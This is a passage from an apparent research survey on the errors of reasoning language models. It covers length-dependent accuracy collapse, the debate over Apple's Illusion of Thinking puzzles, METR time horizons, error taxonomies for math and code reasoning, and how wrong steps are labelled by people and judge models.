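| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

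GPT-5 handled a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, though their implied accuracies differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Even the largest ordinary models in the test could not add more than six numbers without writing out their working.

### Noise that crosses a threshold

The running-total experiments show that accuracy falls but give no formula for how fast. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, derive one from *attention*, the part of a language model that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. To add two long numbers, a model needs to attend to only one digit from each number and a carry at each step. They argue that it also attends slightly to all the other digits, and that the resulting small errors add up.

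They imagine a perfect network for the task and assume that the real model behaves like a copy of it with slightly wrong parameters. Just before the model outputs a token, it computes a vector, or list of numbers, that differs from the perfect network's vector by some error. The output layer picks the token nearest to the model's vector, so the model outputs a wrong token only when the size of the error exceeds a threshold, τ. The whole answer is right if the error stays below τ at every token.

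The next assumption concerns how large that error is likely to be. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that it can point in q independent directions, roughly one for each plausible wrong token, and that its component in each direction follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance v. The variance grows with the length of the task, c:

v = σ²c^(2α)

σ sets the basic level of noise. If the stray contributions from different tokens were unrelated, they would partly cancel and α would be ½. If they were all in the same direction, α would be 1, the value that Raju and Netrapalli use.

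The accuracy is then the probability that the squares of q such components add up to less than τ². This is a standard result in statistics (the chi-squared distribution), and with r = qσ²/τ² it gives

accuracy = γ(q/2, q / (2rc^(2α))) / Γ(q/2)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and γ is the integral that defines Γ, but with the second value in the brackets as its upper limit. With α fixed, the only two numbers left to fit are r, the noise relative to the threshold, and q, the number of directions.

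For q = 2 and α = 1, the formula shrinks to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²))

Take r = 0.0001, which is close to several of the values fitted to real models. At c = 50, rc² is 0.25, so the accuracy is 1 − e⁻⁴, or 0.98. The table compares this curve with a pᵗ curve chosen to match it at length 100, which requires p to be about 0.9954:

| Length | Noise formula | pᵗ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
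| 50 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 2,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |

Accuracy starts to fall at once under pᵗ, but under the noise formula it stays close to perfect for a while and then drops sharply. That drop could easily look like the sudden loss of an ability, even though the noise has grown smoothly.

For very long tasks the order reverses, and the noise formula gives the higher accuracy. When x is small, γ(q/2, x) is approximately x^(q/2) divided by q/2. Since x is proportional to c^(−2α), accuracy falls as c^(−αq). For q = 2 and α = 1 that is c⁻², so doubling the length of an already very long task cuts accuracy to a quarter. The paper's main text gives the exponent as −2αq, which must be an error, because the appendix is consistent with −αq.

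Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with thinking on, using about 200,000 prompts. There were eight tasks:

- reversing a list
- repeatedly multiplying a number by one value and adding another
- choosing the non-adjacent items in a list that have the largest sum
- writing out the first moves of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle
- adding two numbers
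- adding two numbers by a prescribed method
- adding binary numbers
- multiplying a long number by 7,869

The curve fitted well almost everywhere. They report that a formula with independent errors at each output token did not.

The curve completely failed to fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would break the assumption of a single underlying network. When they made the model follow one fixed method, the curve fitted again.

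It is less clear how much this proves about attention. Each combination of model and task gets its own r and q, so the formula describes the shape of the decline but can't predict where it will come on a new task. The fitted values of q, which is supposed to be a number of directions, run from 0.24 to 13.9, and values below 1 are hard to interpret. The 0.24 comes from the failed case, but the repaired one still gives 0.56. Setting α to ½ fits about as well as setting it to 1. Nobody measured the stray attention itself, and other kinds of error that accumulate up to a threshold might produce a similar curve.

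The best support for the mechanism comes from a prompting experiment. Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to treat each number as a polynomial, so that every digit carried a label for its place (the 3 in 352 becomes 3x²). The labels should make it easier for the model to attend to the right digit. With the polynomial prompt, Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary prompt. But the polynomial prompt also changed the method of multiplication, which may have helped too.

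Raju and Netrapalli offer their model as an alternative to an older explanation. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on multiplication and on choosing non-adjacent items. By Raju and Netrapalli's account, it suggested that these networks can't compose functions, that is, feed the result of one operation into the next many times over. Writing a chain of thought removes much of that limit, because each written result becomes input for the next step. The reasoning models that Raju and Netrapalli tested were close to perfect on short versions of such tasks and declined along the expected curve, which fits a model that can compose operations but does so with some noise. Composition may still be the obstacle when a model has to answer without writing anything down, as with the ordinary models that could not add more than six numbers. Even then, a network could in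 theory add the numbers in parallel.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known claim that reasoning breaks down on harder problems comes from a team at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
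- **Checker Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers along a line, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

A simulator checked every move in the final answers and in the attempts within the chains. The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3, running each puzzle 25 times per model. On small puzzles, the versions without thinking did as well or better with fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones.

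The chains also changed as the puzzles grew. On small puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it found correct solutions late, after many wrong attempts. On large puzzles, it found no correct solutions and often stuck with an early wrong attempt for the rest of the chain. Reasoning models wrote longer chains as puzzles grew, but near the point where accuracy collapsed, their chains got shorter again, even though they were well under their 64,000-token limit.

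The team then put the solution method for Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. The same thing happened with Checker Jumping.

Critics quickly found that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat with room for k people can take n pairs across only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs, but the Apple team had used one with six or more pairs and marked models wrong for failing to solve those puzzles.

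Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflected limits on output. A solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, which at about 10 tokens each would take some 330,000 tokens, far beyond the token limit. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the solution, they did very well at 15 disks, using under 5,000 tokens. The test was small, but it shows that the models could state the method.

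But output limits do not explain where the collapse happened. By Lawsen's figures, a 64,000-token allowance is enough for 12 disks, while most models had collapsed before nine. A solution for eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is 4% of the allowance. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limits and argues instead that models stop before they have to, quoting one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Some surely do, and it is a mistake to count those truncated answers as failed reasoning. But Shojaee and colleagues report that the first illegal move on an eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40, and stopping early does not explain illegal moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also tested Tower of Hanoi, with a 30,000-token allowance. No answer was cut off, so token limits were not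 the main constraint there either.

Shojaee and colleagues answered another objection, that long answers inevitably contain errors because models pick each token partly at random. They ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off, and it collapsed at eight disks. With randomness on, it still solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. This rules out random token choice as the main cause, but not the kind of noise that Raju and Netrapalli describe, which arises before the model picks a token.

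In their revision, the Apple team dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but kept their central claim. In the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Shojaee and colleagues write that frontier reasoning models "face a complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities" and "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks". In the conclusion of their revised preprint, they write more tentatively that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

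### Carrying out a plan and finding one

Sinha and colleagues accept that accuracy collapses but object to calling this a failure of reasoning. They distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). In their view, a model that makes dozens of correct Tower of Hanoi moves before going wrong has the right plan but fails to execute it. Their view fits the finding that putting the method into the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues take the same finding as a sign that models are weak at following logical steps. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether reliable execution counts as part of reasoning.

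For Tower of Hanoi, execution is the better explanation, and the shape of the decline suggests that errors accumulate towards a threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If its accuracy there was 95%, a constant error rate per move would give about 66% with eight disks, while the noise formula with q = 2 would give about 4%. Almost none of the solutions in Claude's chains were right at eight disks or more.

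Raju and Netrapalli tested the same idea more directly. They supplied a simple rule for every move, shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would not help, and asked for only the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. Accuracy still collapsed, following the curve their formula predicts. According to their fitted values, the chance of success falls to one half at about 130 moves for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 37 for DeepSeek-R1. The second figure is surprisingly low, because DeepSeek-R1 solved some of the 255-move puzzles in the Apple tests. Familiarity with the ordinary puzzle may have helped it there, though the prompts also differed in several ways.

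Length alone can't explain some of the Apple results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks, but with twelve it made an error within the first 50 moves. Perhaps it approached the larger puzzle differently, as Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have done with long sums.

River Crossing is a clearer exception. With three pairs, the solution takes only 11 moves, yet the same model typically broke a rule after about four. Length does not explain this failure, since the model could make 31 correct moves in another puzzle. Lawsen points out that each Tower of Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search among many possible moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that an 11-move puzzle has few possibilities to search, and suspect that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training. On either account, the model lacked a workable plan, so carrying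 out its moves more carefully would not have solved the puzzle.

The same is true of many hard mathematics problems. In the cosine chain, Qwen2-7B-Instruct used a false identity at the third step, too early for errors to have accumulated.

Two experiments can help tell these failures apart. The first is to give the model the plan. If it then succeeds, planning was the obstacle, and if it fails at the same point, execution probably was. The second is to let the model try again. Claude Opus later proved all 26 of the classical results it had first got wrong, so it can't have lacked the ideas. In the second batch of First Proof, by contrast, none of the four systems produced an acceptable proof for three of the ten problems, and a missing idea is a more plausible reason there. Repeated failure alone doesn't show that an idea is missing, though, because a model with a 99% chance of getting each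 step right will almost never complete a thousand steps in a row, however often it tries.

### What time horizons show about step accuracy

In practice, models have become much better at completing long tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks this with a measure called the time horizon, a name similar to the horizon length in the compounding formula. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. It found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues'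 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

If each minute of human work were one step, a model would need 99.4% accuracy per step to have an even chance of completing 110 steps. Each doubling of the horizon would mean that the rate of uncorrected errors per step had halved. Four doublings would extend the horizon to about 29 hours and raise the required accuracy to 99.96%, only about 0.6 percentage points higher.

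However, a minute of human work is not really a step. To calculate horizons, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of human time (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*), instead of using pᵗ. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Under the compounding formula, making a task 15 times as long should make it much harder, whatever its original length.

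The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including those for tasks that no human tester completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

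Models that can complete longer tasks don't necessarily make fewer errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes this growth in task length mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with stronger reasoning and tool use. A programmer or a model can finish a long job despite quite a high error rate by running the code and fixing what fails.

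Much of the growth depends on models being able to write out their work. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on questions from 43 benchmarks without any chain of thought. GPT-5.5 had an even chance of correctly answering questions that take a person about three minutes, and this horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. On METR's software tasks, even o3, an older model, reached about 110 minutes when it could write out its work. The two horizons can't be compared directly because the tasks differ, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by the choice of tasks alone.

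METR's latest update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and models did much worse on them. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In another task, Newsroom America reports, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. A test can be useless even if its code has no errors, so higher accuracy per step would probably not have helped much.

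## What kinds of error are there, and does the mix change with difficulty?

The mix of errors changes as tasks get harder for a model, and the change depends on what makes them harder. For instance, models make more arithmetic mistakes when inputs are extreme, and they argue more vaguely and leave out more parts when proofs are harder. The evidence for these changes is weaker than the evidence that errors become more frequent, because researchers use different categories and often have another language model classify the errors.

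People sort errors because different errors need different remedies. A calculator helps with an arithmetic mistake but not with a wrong method. Categories can also help in training. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) uses them to train process reward models, which score each step of a chain.

Some teams choose their error categories in advance, some borrow them from research on students' mistakes, and others read failed chains of thought and group the errors they find.

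### Categories fixed in advance

In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) chose nine error categories for testing process reward models and other checkers, and put them in three groups. Simplicity covers steps that add nothing, soundness covers steps that are false, and sensitivity mostly covers missing conditions and subtle traps. The examples below are invented variations on the cosine problem of finding n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568° = cos 208°.

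| Group | What the checker must handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Redundancy | The chain works out sin 208° and never uses it |
| Simplicity | Circular logic | The chain turns cos 208° into cos 152°, then back into cos 208° |
| Soundness | A claim that contradicts a known fact | "Cosine repeats every 270°" |
| Soundness | A contradiction between steps | cos 208° is negative in one step and positive in a later one |
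| Soundness | A rule from another domain | "sin θ = sin(180° − θ), so cosine obeys the same rule" |
| Soundness | Confidence in a false claim | "cos 208° is certainly positive" |
| Sensitivity | A missing condition | The chain answers n = 208, ignoring the limit of 180 |
| Sensitivity | A subtle trap | "cos(180° − θ) = cos(θ − 180°) = cos θ", where only the first equality is true |
| Sensitivity | Several correct solutions | The checker must accept every valid route to 152 |

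The last category contains no errors, and redundant steps don't make a chain wrong either. The categories also overlap by definition, because a rule from the wrong domain and an overconfident mistake are both special cases of a claim that contradicts a known fact.

To build *PRMBench*, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions to contain a given type of error, with roughly 750 examples of each type. The benchmark can therefore show which errors checkers miss, but not which errors models tend to make. Checkers did worst on simplicity, where four commercial models averaged 63.3 out of 100, compared with 70.5 on soundness.

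One of the benchmark's examples shows how hard it can be to tell the categories apart. The task is to compute a product of two squared sines, but the chain takes a detour through the formula for a sum of sines. It then describes the detour as unhelpful and gives the right answer, 1/8. Song and colleagues mark eight steps in a row as wrong and describe the detour as contradicting established principles. But the sum formula is a true identity, and the chain applies it correctly at first. The only false steps are the two that evaluate the sum as √2, when it is about 1.31. By the benchmark's definitions, most of the detour looks redundant rather than false.

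Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, used a shorter list. They studied wrong answers to problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, which they posed in nine languages other than English. Their five categories, with their own examples, are:

- **Problem comprehension:** the question asks for a perimeter, and the model computes an area.
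- **Conceptual:** the model uses the formula for a circle's area to find its circumference.
- **Reasoning:** from "if A then B", the model concludes "if B then A".
- **Calculation:** the model sets up 3 × 7 correctly and gets 22.
- **Output generation:** the model leaves out the required answer box, or writes "The next step is" over and over.

### Categories borrowed from teaching

Teachers have long sorted mistakes by what went wrong in the student's head. Yang and Li (2026), in *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, adapted a scheme that Zehetmeier and colleagues published in 2015 for students learning to program. The original had seven classes. Yang and Li dropped two that describe clumsy but correct work and kept five. The examples are again invented:

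- **Mental typo or sloppy work:** the student copies 208 as 280.
- **Knowledge gap:** the student doesn't know how often cosine repeats.
- **Misconception:** the student believes that cosine, like sine, stays the same when θ becomes 180° − θ.
- **Wrong choice:** the student reaches for the law of cosines, which is about the sides of triangles.
- **Structural blindness:** the student solves the equation but fails to connect it with the limits on n.

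Yang and Li used the scheme to have models generate mistakes as practice material for tutors and trainee teachers. They did not use it to classify errors that models had made on their own. Their results still show that the classes fit language models poorly. When asked for an error caused by a knowledge gap, models often wrote that they weren't sure, which Yang and Li counted as a refusal. All 424 refusals that their filter caught in the main trial were for this class. A model solving a problem usually writes down a formula even when it lacks the right one, so a knowledge gap can look just like a false belief.

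### Categories drawn from failed chains

Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, waited until they had the failures before choosing categories. They gave four reasoning models 427 Python programs and asked them to work out what each program would output, without running it. Running the programs gave the right answers. Three of the authors labelled the failed chains, and the whole team then grouped them by "open card sorting", in which each failure is a card and people put similar cards together until the piles make sense. They ended up with nine piles:

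- **Computation:** a model evaluates 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8.
- **Indexing:** a model treats two neighbouring items in a list as the same item.
- **Control flow:** a model judges an "if" condition true when it is false.
- **Skipped statements:** a model leaves out updates inside a loop and jumps to the result.
- **Misreported output:** a model correctly reaches "aaayyyaba" and then reports "aaayyyaab".
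- **Misread input:** a model gets the length of the input wrong.
- **Misjudged built-in functions:** a model can't work out the hash that a library function returns.
- **Hallucination:** a model makes up large numbers instead of computing them.
- **Lack of verification:** a model accepts 2,639 as a prime factor without checking, though it equals 7 × 13 × 29.

*Reasoning Jury* also derives its error categories from data. Categories made this way fit the failures they came from but may not apply elsewhere. For example, "misjudged built-in functions" means little outside programming.

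Computation errors were the largest group, so Abdollahi and colleagues tested a remedy. For each of 439 such errors, they wrote a line of Python that computed the correct value, then gave the model that value and the correct part of its chain and asked it to finish. This fixed 258 of the errors (59%). In the other cases, some models failed to use the value properly, and some had also mishandled a loop or made a new mistake.

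The 58% is sometimes a poor guide to what tools can do. People had already found each mistake and written the correct calculation, whereas a model working alone would have to detect when it needed help. But a model allowed to run the whole program would not need to simulate it.

### The cosine error under three schemes

On the cosine problem, Qwen2-7B-Instruct wrote cosine's symmetry about 180° as cos θ = cos(180° − θ) instead of cos θ = cos(360° − θ). Everyone can agree on where the error is, but its type is much less clear.

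| Scheme | Possible labels | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | False claim, or rule from another domain | Whether the model borrowed the formula from sine, for which it is true |
| Barua and colleagues | Conceptual, or reasoning | Whether the model remembered the formula wrongly or derived it wrongly from the symmetry |
| Yang and Li | Sloppy work, knowledge gap, or misconception | Whether the model wrote 180 for 360 by accident, lacked the formula, or had learned a false one |

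The student scheme is the hardest to apply because it classifies errors by cause, and the cause isn't clear from the text alone. A teacher could find it by asking the student or setting three similar problems. For a model, we can run it again many times. If the false formula appears once in 20 attempts, it was probably a slip, and if it appears every time, the model has probably learned something false.

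### Failures of long chains

None of the three schemes was designed for a chain that finds the right answer and then gives a different one. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, call this overthinking and classify it separately from logical errors, arithmetic errors, and a last group for formatting, hallucination and other errors. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 500 problems from MATH. It failed on 72, and in 19 of those (26%) it had reached the right answer earlier in its chain.

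The only error in such a chain may be a bad decision to keep going. To test whether hesitation caused these failures, Lotfi and colleagues made 50 words and word fragments, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", less likely at every point in the chain. Across five models and five benchmarks, chains became 12% to 23% shorter on average, and accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved. Making random words less likely had almost no effect. Hesitation therefore seems to cause some of these failures, though reasoning models also need to change course when they have made a mistake.

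Looping is a more extreme failure to stop, in which a model keeps repeating the same phrase or argument and may never give an answer. Lotfi and colleagues cite earlier work that found it mostly in small models and in models trained to imitate larger ones. Barua and colleagues classify it under output generation, and saw endless repetition when models reasoned in languages with little training data. The circular logic in *PRMBench* is milder because the chain returns to an earlier step and then continues.

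A truncated chain reaches its length limit before the model has finished, and it may contain no false step. The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* was partly about whether to count such chains as failures of reasoning. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, suggests that they can make up most of the failures. It tested three reasoning models on 15 competition-level problems, for 45 attempts in all. Of the 11 errors, 8 were sound approaches cut off by the length limit. Another 2 were logical errors in which different models reached the same wrong answer through the same invalid step. When the limit was raised, one model also refuted its own answer and then submitted it anyway.

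The sample is too small to give a useful percentage. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the share of truncations is 48% to 91%, and an exact calculation for 8 out of 11 gives a wider interval, about 39% to 94%. Both treat the 11 errors as independent, although several may come from the same problem. The count is also puzzling, because 11 wrong attempts would leave at least four problems that all three models solved, but the paper refers to only one.

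Even so, the result matters when comparing easy problems with hard ones, because harder problems need longer chains and a fixed length limit cuts off more of them. Researchers who don't separate truncated chains from the rest can easily report a rise in "reasoning errors" that a higher limit would remove.

### Do harder proofs fail differently?

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, tested directly whether the mix changes with difficulty. They collected 200 proof problems, from junior high school to undergraduate level, and sorted them by hand into four levels of difficulty. Ten reasoning models attempted them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged each proof and ticked every failure mode that applied, from a list of ten plus "others":

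| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Transformation error | To show that a series converges, the model proves only that its terms tend to zero |
| Over-generalisation | The model checks n = 1, 3 and 5, then claims the result for every n |
| Invalid construction | The model relies on a function that is linear everywhere but differentiable nowhere |
| Wrong division | The model treats functions as always positive, always zero or always negative, and forgets those that change sign |
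| Circular reasoning | The model assumes what it has to prove |
| Logic violation | From a < b and c < d, the model concludes that a − c < b − d |
| Hidden assumption | The model differentiates a function known only to be continuous |
| Boundary neglect | The model calls √x differentiable from 0 to 1 without checking 0 |
| Vague argument | The model calls a result obvious and gives no reason |
| Incomplete proof | In a proof by induction, the model never shows how one case leads to the next |

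The models solved between 14% and 59.5% of the problems, and accuracy generally fell as difficulty increased. The same four kinds of error were the most common for every model and at all four difficulty levels: logic violations, hidden assumptions, vague arguments and incomplete proofs. Guo and colleagues conclude that the pattern of errors depends little on difficulty.

In their more detailed analysis, however, the shares of logic violations, vague arguments and incomplete proofs tended to rise with difficulty, while the share of hidden assumptions fell slightly. The same four modes can remain the most common while their shares change, so this work is not evidence that the mix stays constant.

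Part of the rise may come from the judge. Guo and colleagues found that Gemini graded too strictly and sometimes marked a proof incomplete for using an advanced theorem without proving it, even when the theorem was correct and the problem allowed it. Harder problems probably need more such theorems. The four difficulty levels also reflect how complex people found the reference solutions, which is often a poor predictor of how hard a problem is for a model.

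The judge also saw only the finished proofs, not the chains of thought behind them. If a model tried five approaches and abandoned four, the judge would label errors only in the fifth. These results therefore describe the errors that remain in a model's final answer, which are a small part of the errors in a long chain.

### Making the same tasks harder

A cleaner test keeps the tasks the same and makes them harder for the model. Abdollahi and colleagues did this, though they didn't set out to study difficulty. They ran each program on five ordinary inputs and five "edge" inputs, such as empty strings and the largest allowed numbers. They also used invalid inputs, which the table leaves out. The programs came from HumanEval+, a set of fairly simple coding tasks, and from the medium and hard problems in LiveCodeBench. The table's failure rates and shares come from adding up the team's counts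 for the four models.

| | HumanEval+, ordinary | HumanEval+, edge | LiveCodeBench, ordinary | LiveCodeBench, edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure rate** | 4.8% | 10.6% | 6.6% | 10.9% |
| Computation | 35% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Indexing | 11% | 7% | 16% | 6% |
| Control flow | 3% | 2% | 9% | 8% |
| Skipped statements | 13% | 9% | 11% | 4% |
| Misreported output | 9% | 15% | 10% | 3% |
| Misread input | 12% | 9% | 2% | 7% |
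| Built-in functions | 11% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Hallucination | 2% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| Lack of verification | 3% | 4% | 9% | 9% |

On LiveCodeBench, edge inputs raised the failure rate from 6.6% to 10.9%, and the share of computation errors rose from 40% to 60%. This makes sense because a program's branches and loops stay the same when the numbers get bigger, but the arithmetic gets harder. Edge inputs made misreported outputs more common on HumanEval+ but less common on LiveCodeBench.

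The mix of errors also differs between the two collections. Control-flow errors and failures of verification each make up about three times as large a share of errors on LiveCodeBench, where the programs have more branches, as on HumanEval+. Misjudged built-in functions almost disappear on LiveCodeBench. Abdollahi and colleagues attribute the first difference to difficulty and the second to content, since HumanEval+ seems to rely more on Python's built-in functions. But content may explain much of both differences. LiveCodeBench is supposed to be much harder, yet on edge inputs the models failed hardly more often on it than on HumanEval+. Across the whole study, the programs that models failed on had fewer branches on average than those they handled correctly.

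Compression also makes the same problems harder for a model. Developers often store a model's parameters with fewer bits so that it runs more cheaply, and this is called quantization. Lotfi and colleagues compressed their small model in several ways and gave it the same 500 problems again:

| Version of the model | Failures | Right answer reached, then dropped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 72 | 19 | 26% |
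| GPTQ, 3-bit | 142 | 39 | 27% |
| FlatQuant, 4-bit | 168 | 64 | 38% |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 265 | 139 | 52% |

After compression with AWQ, dropping a right answer became the most common way to fail. GPTQ, another compression method, nearly doubled failures but hardly changed the share that came from dropping a right answer. So a model can fail much more often on the same problems without failing in a different way. AWQ's effect was strongest where the full model was already uncertain about the next word, and the compressed model tended to write words like "Wait" at those points. Its chains on these problems were four and a half times as long.

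Barua and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model the same AIME problems in nine languages and had it reason either in English or in the language of the question. They classified 100 wrong answers for each language and setting. When the model reasoned in English, 47.6% of the errors were reasoning errors and 0.7% were output failures, such as endless repetition. When it reasoned in the language of the question, reasoning errors fell to 34.4% and output failures rose to 11.3%. Conceptual errors rose slightly, from 21.4% to 24.9%, though in Telugu they doubled from 14% to 28%.

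In both settings, misunderstood questions and calculation errors together made up about 30% of the total. This is consistent with the design, which changed only the language of the chain of thought and kept the question and calculations the same.

Each of these changes mostly produced the errors one would expect. Bigger numbers led to worse arithmetic, and an unfamiliar language led to unstable text. Hard tasks are therefore unlikely to share one typical pattern of errors. Olympiad problems are hard for other reasons, such as needing an unusual idea, and none of these three experiments shows how that kind of difficulty affects the mix of errors.

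### How reliable are the labels?

The shares are accurate only if the labels are, and few teams have tested their labels well. Guo and colleagues had people mark 240 of the proofs, and the human verdicts correlated closely with Gemini's (0.88). But the people only passed or failed each proof, and nobody reported whether they would have chosen the same failure modes as Gemini.

Even the pass rates depend heavily on the judge. Gemini passed 32.5% of the proofs by OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 passed 46.5%, and ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 passed 63.5%. Gemini and Doubao therefore disagreed about at least 62 of the 200 proofs. Judges that disagree about whether a proof contains an error will report different mixes of errors, however carefully the categories are defined.

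People don't agree perfectly on fine categories either. Yang and Li had GPT-5 write 100 wrong answers, each meant to show one of the five student errors. An author judged that 18 of them showed a different error or none, while GPT-5 judged that 8 did. For structural blindness, the vaguest of the five classes, the author rejected half and GPT-5 rejected a fifth. On *PRMBench*, human volunteers scored 83.8 out of 100 at recognising the planted errors, and the best model scored 68.8.

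Agreement with human labels is higher when the categories are broad. Lotfi and colleagues used only four categories and adjusted GPT-5's instructions until it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. That figure may be slightly too high if they measured it on the same examples they used to adjust the instructions. Barua and colleagues had native speakers check 20 answers in each of four languages. They report high agreement but give no number.

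Both teams allowed only one label per wrong answer, which can distort a comparison between easy and hard problems. Barua and colleagues had Gemini pick the most critical mistake in each chain. If a chain on a hard problem contains a wrong method and two wrong sums, the judge will record only the wrong method. If harder problems bring more errors per chain, arithmetic mistakes will therefore seem to become rarer even when they are as common as before. Judges can also overuse a few labels, as in a pilot study on physics where two categories accounted for 74.5% of the judgements.

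*ProcessBench* avoids these difficulties by not labelling errors by type. That was probably wise, since on the hardest problems its annotators often disagreed even about where the first error was.

Some categories of error don't need a judge. A program can detect whether a chain hit its length limit, repeats itself, or contains the right answer before the end, and it can check most of the arithmetic. Counts of these failures at each level of difficulty would be much easier to trust than a model's opinion on whether an error was conceptual or logical.

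## How are wrong steps found by reading the chain?

People, trained scoring models, general language models and proof checkers can all find wrong steps from the text of a chain, but they tend to miss different errors. For example, a method that relies on the known answer can accept a false step if the model could still reach that answer afterward. A method that checks whether each step follows from earlier ones can accept a chain based on a misreading of the question.

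### Human readers

The best-known collection of human judgements on single steps is PRM800K. To make it, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, hired people to label solutions to MATH problems written by a model based on GPT-4. Each labeller saw the problem, its correct final answer and the solution, and gave each step one of three labels:

- **Positive:** the step is correct and reasonable, its calculations are easy to verify, and it makes progress.
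- **Neutral:** the step meets the same standard but makes no progress.
- **Negative:** anything else.

A true step can count as negative if it skips a long calculation. In nearly all of the data, labellers stopped at the first negative step. They saw the final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings, but no reference solution, because the team did not want to bias them towards one route. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

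After filtering, PRM800K had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. It can't be used to estimate how often the model made errors, because the team mostly chose solutions that its current scoring model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer.

The annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) were given a standard solution. They looked only for the first "significant" error, a step that is wrong or must be revised to reach the right solution. Such a solution helps when annotators can't solve the problem themselves, but it may also make a valid, unusual approach look wrong.

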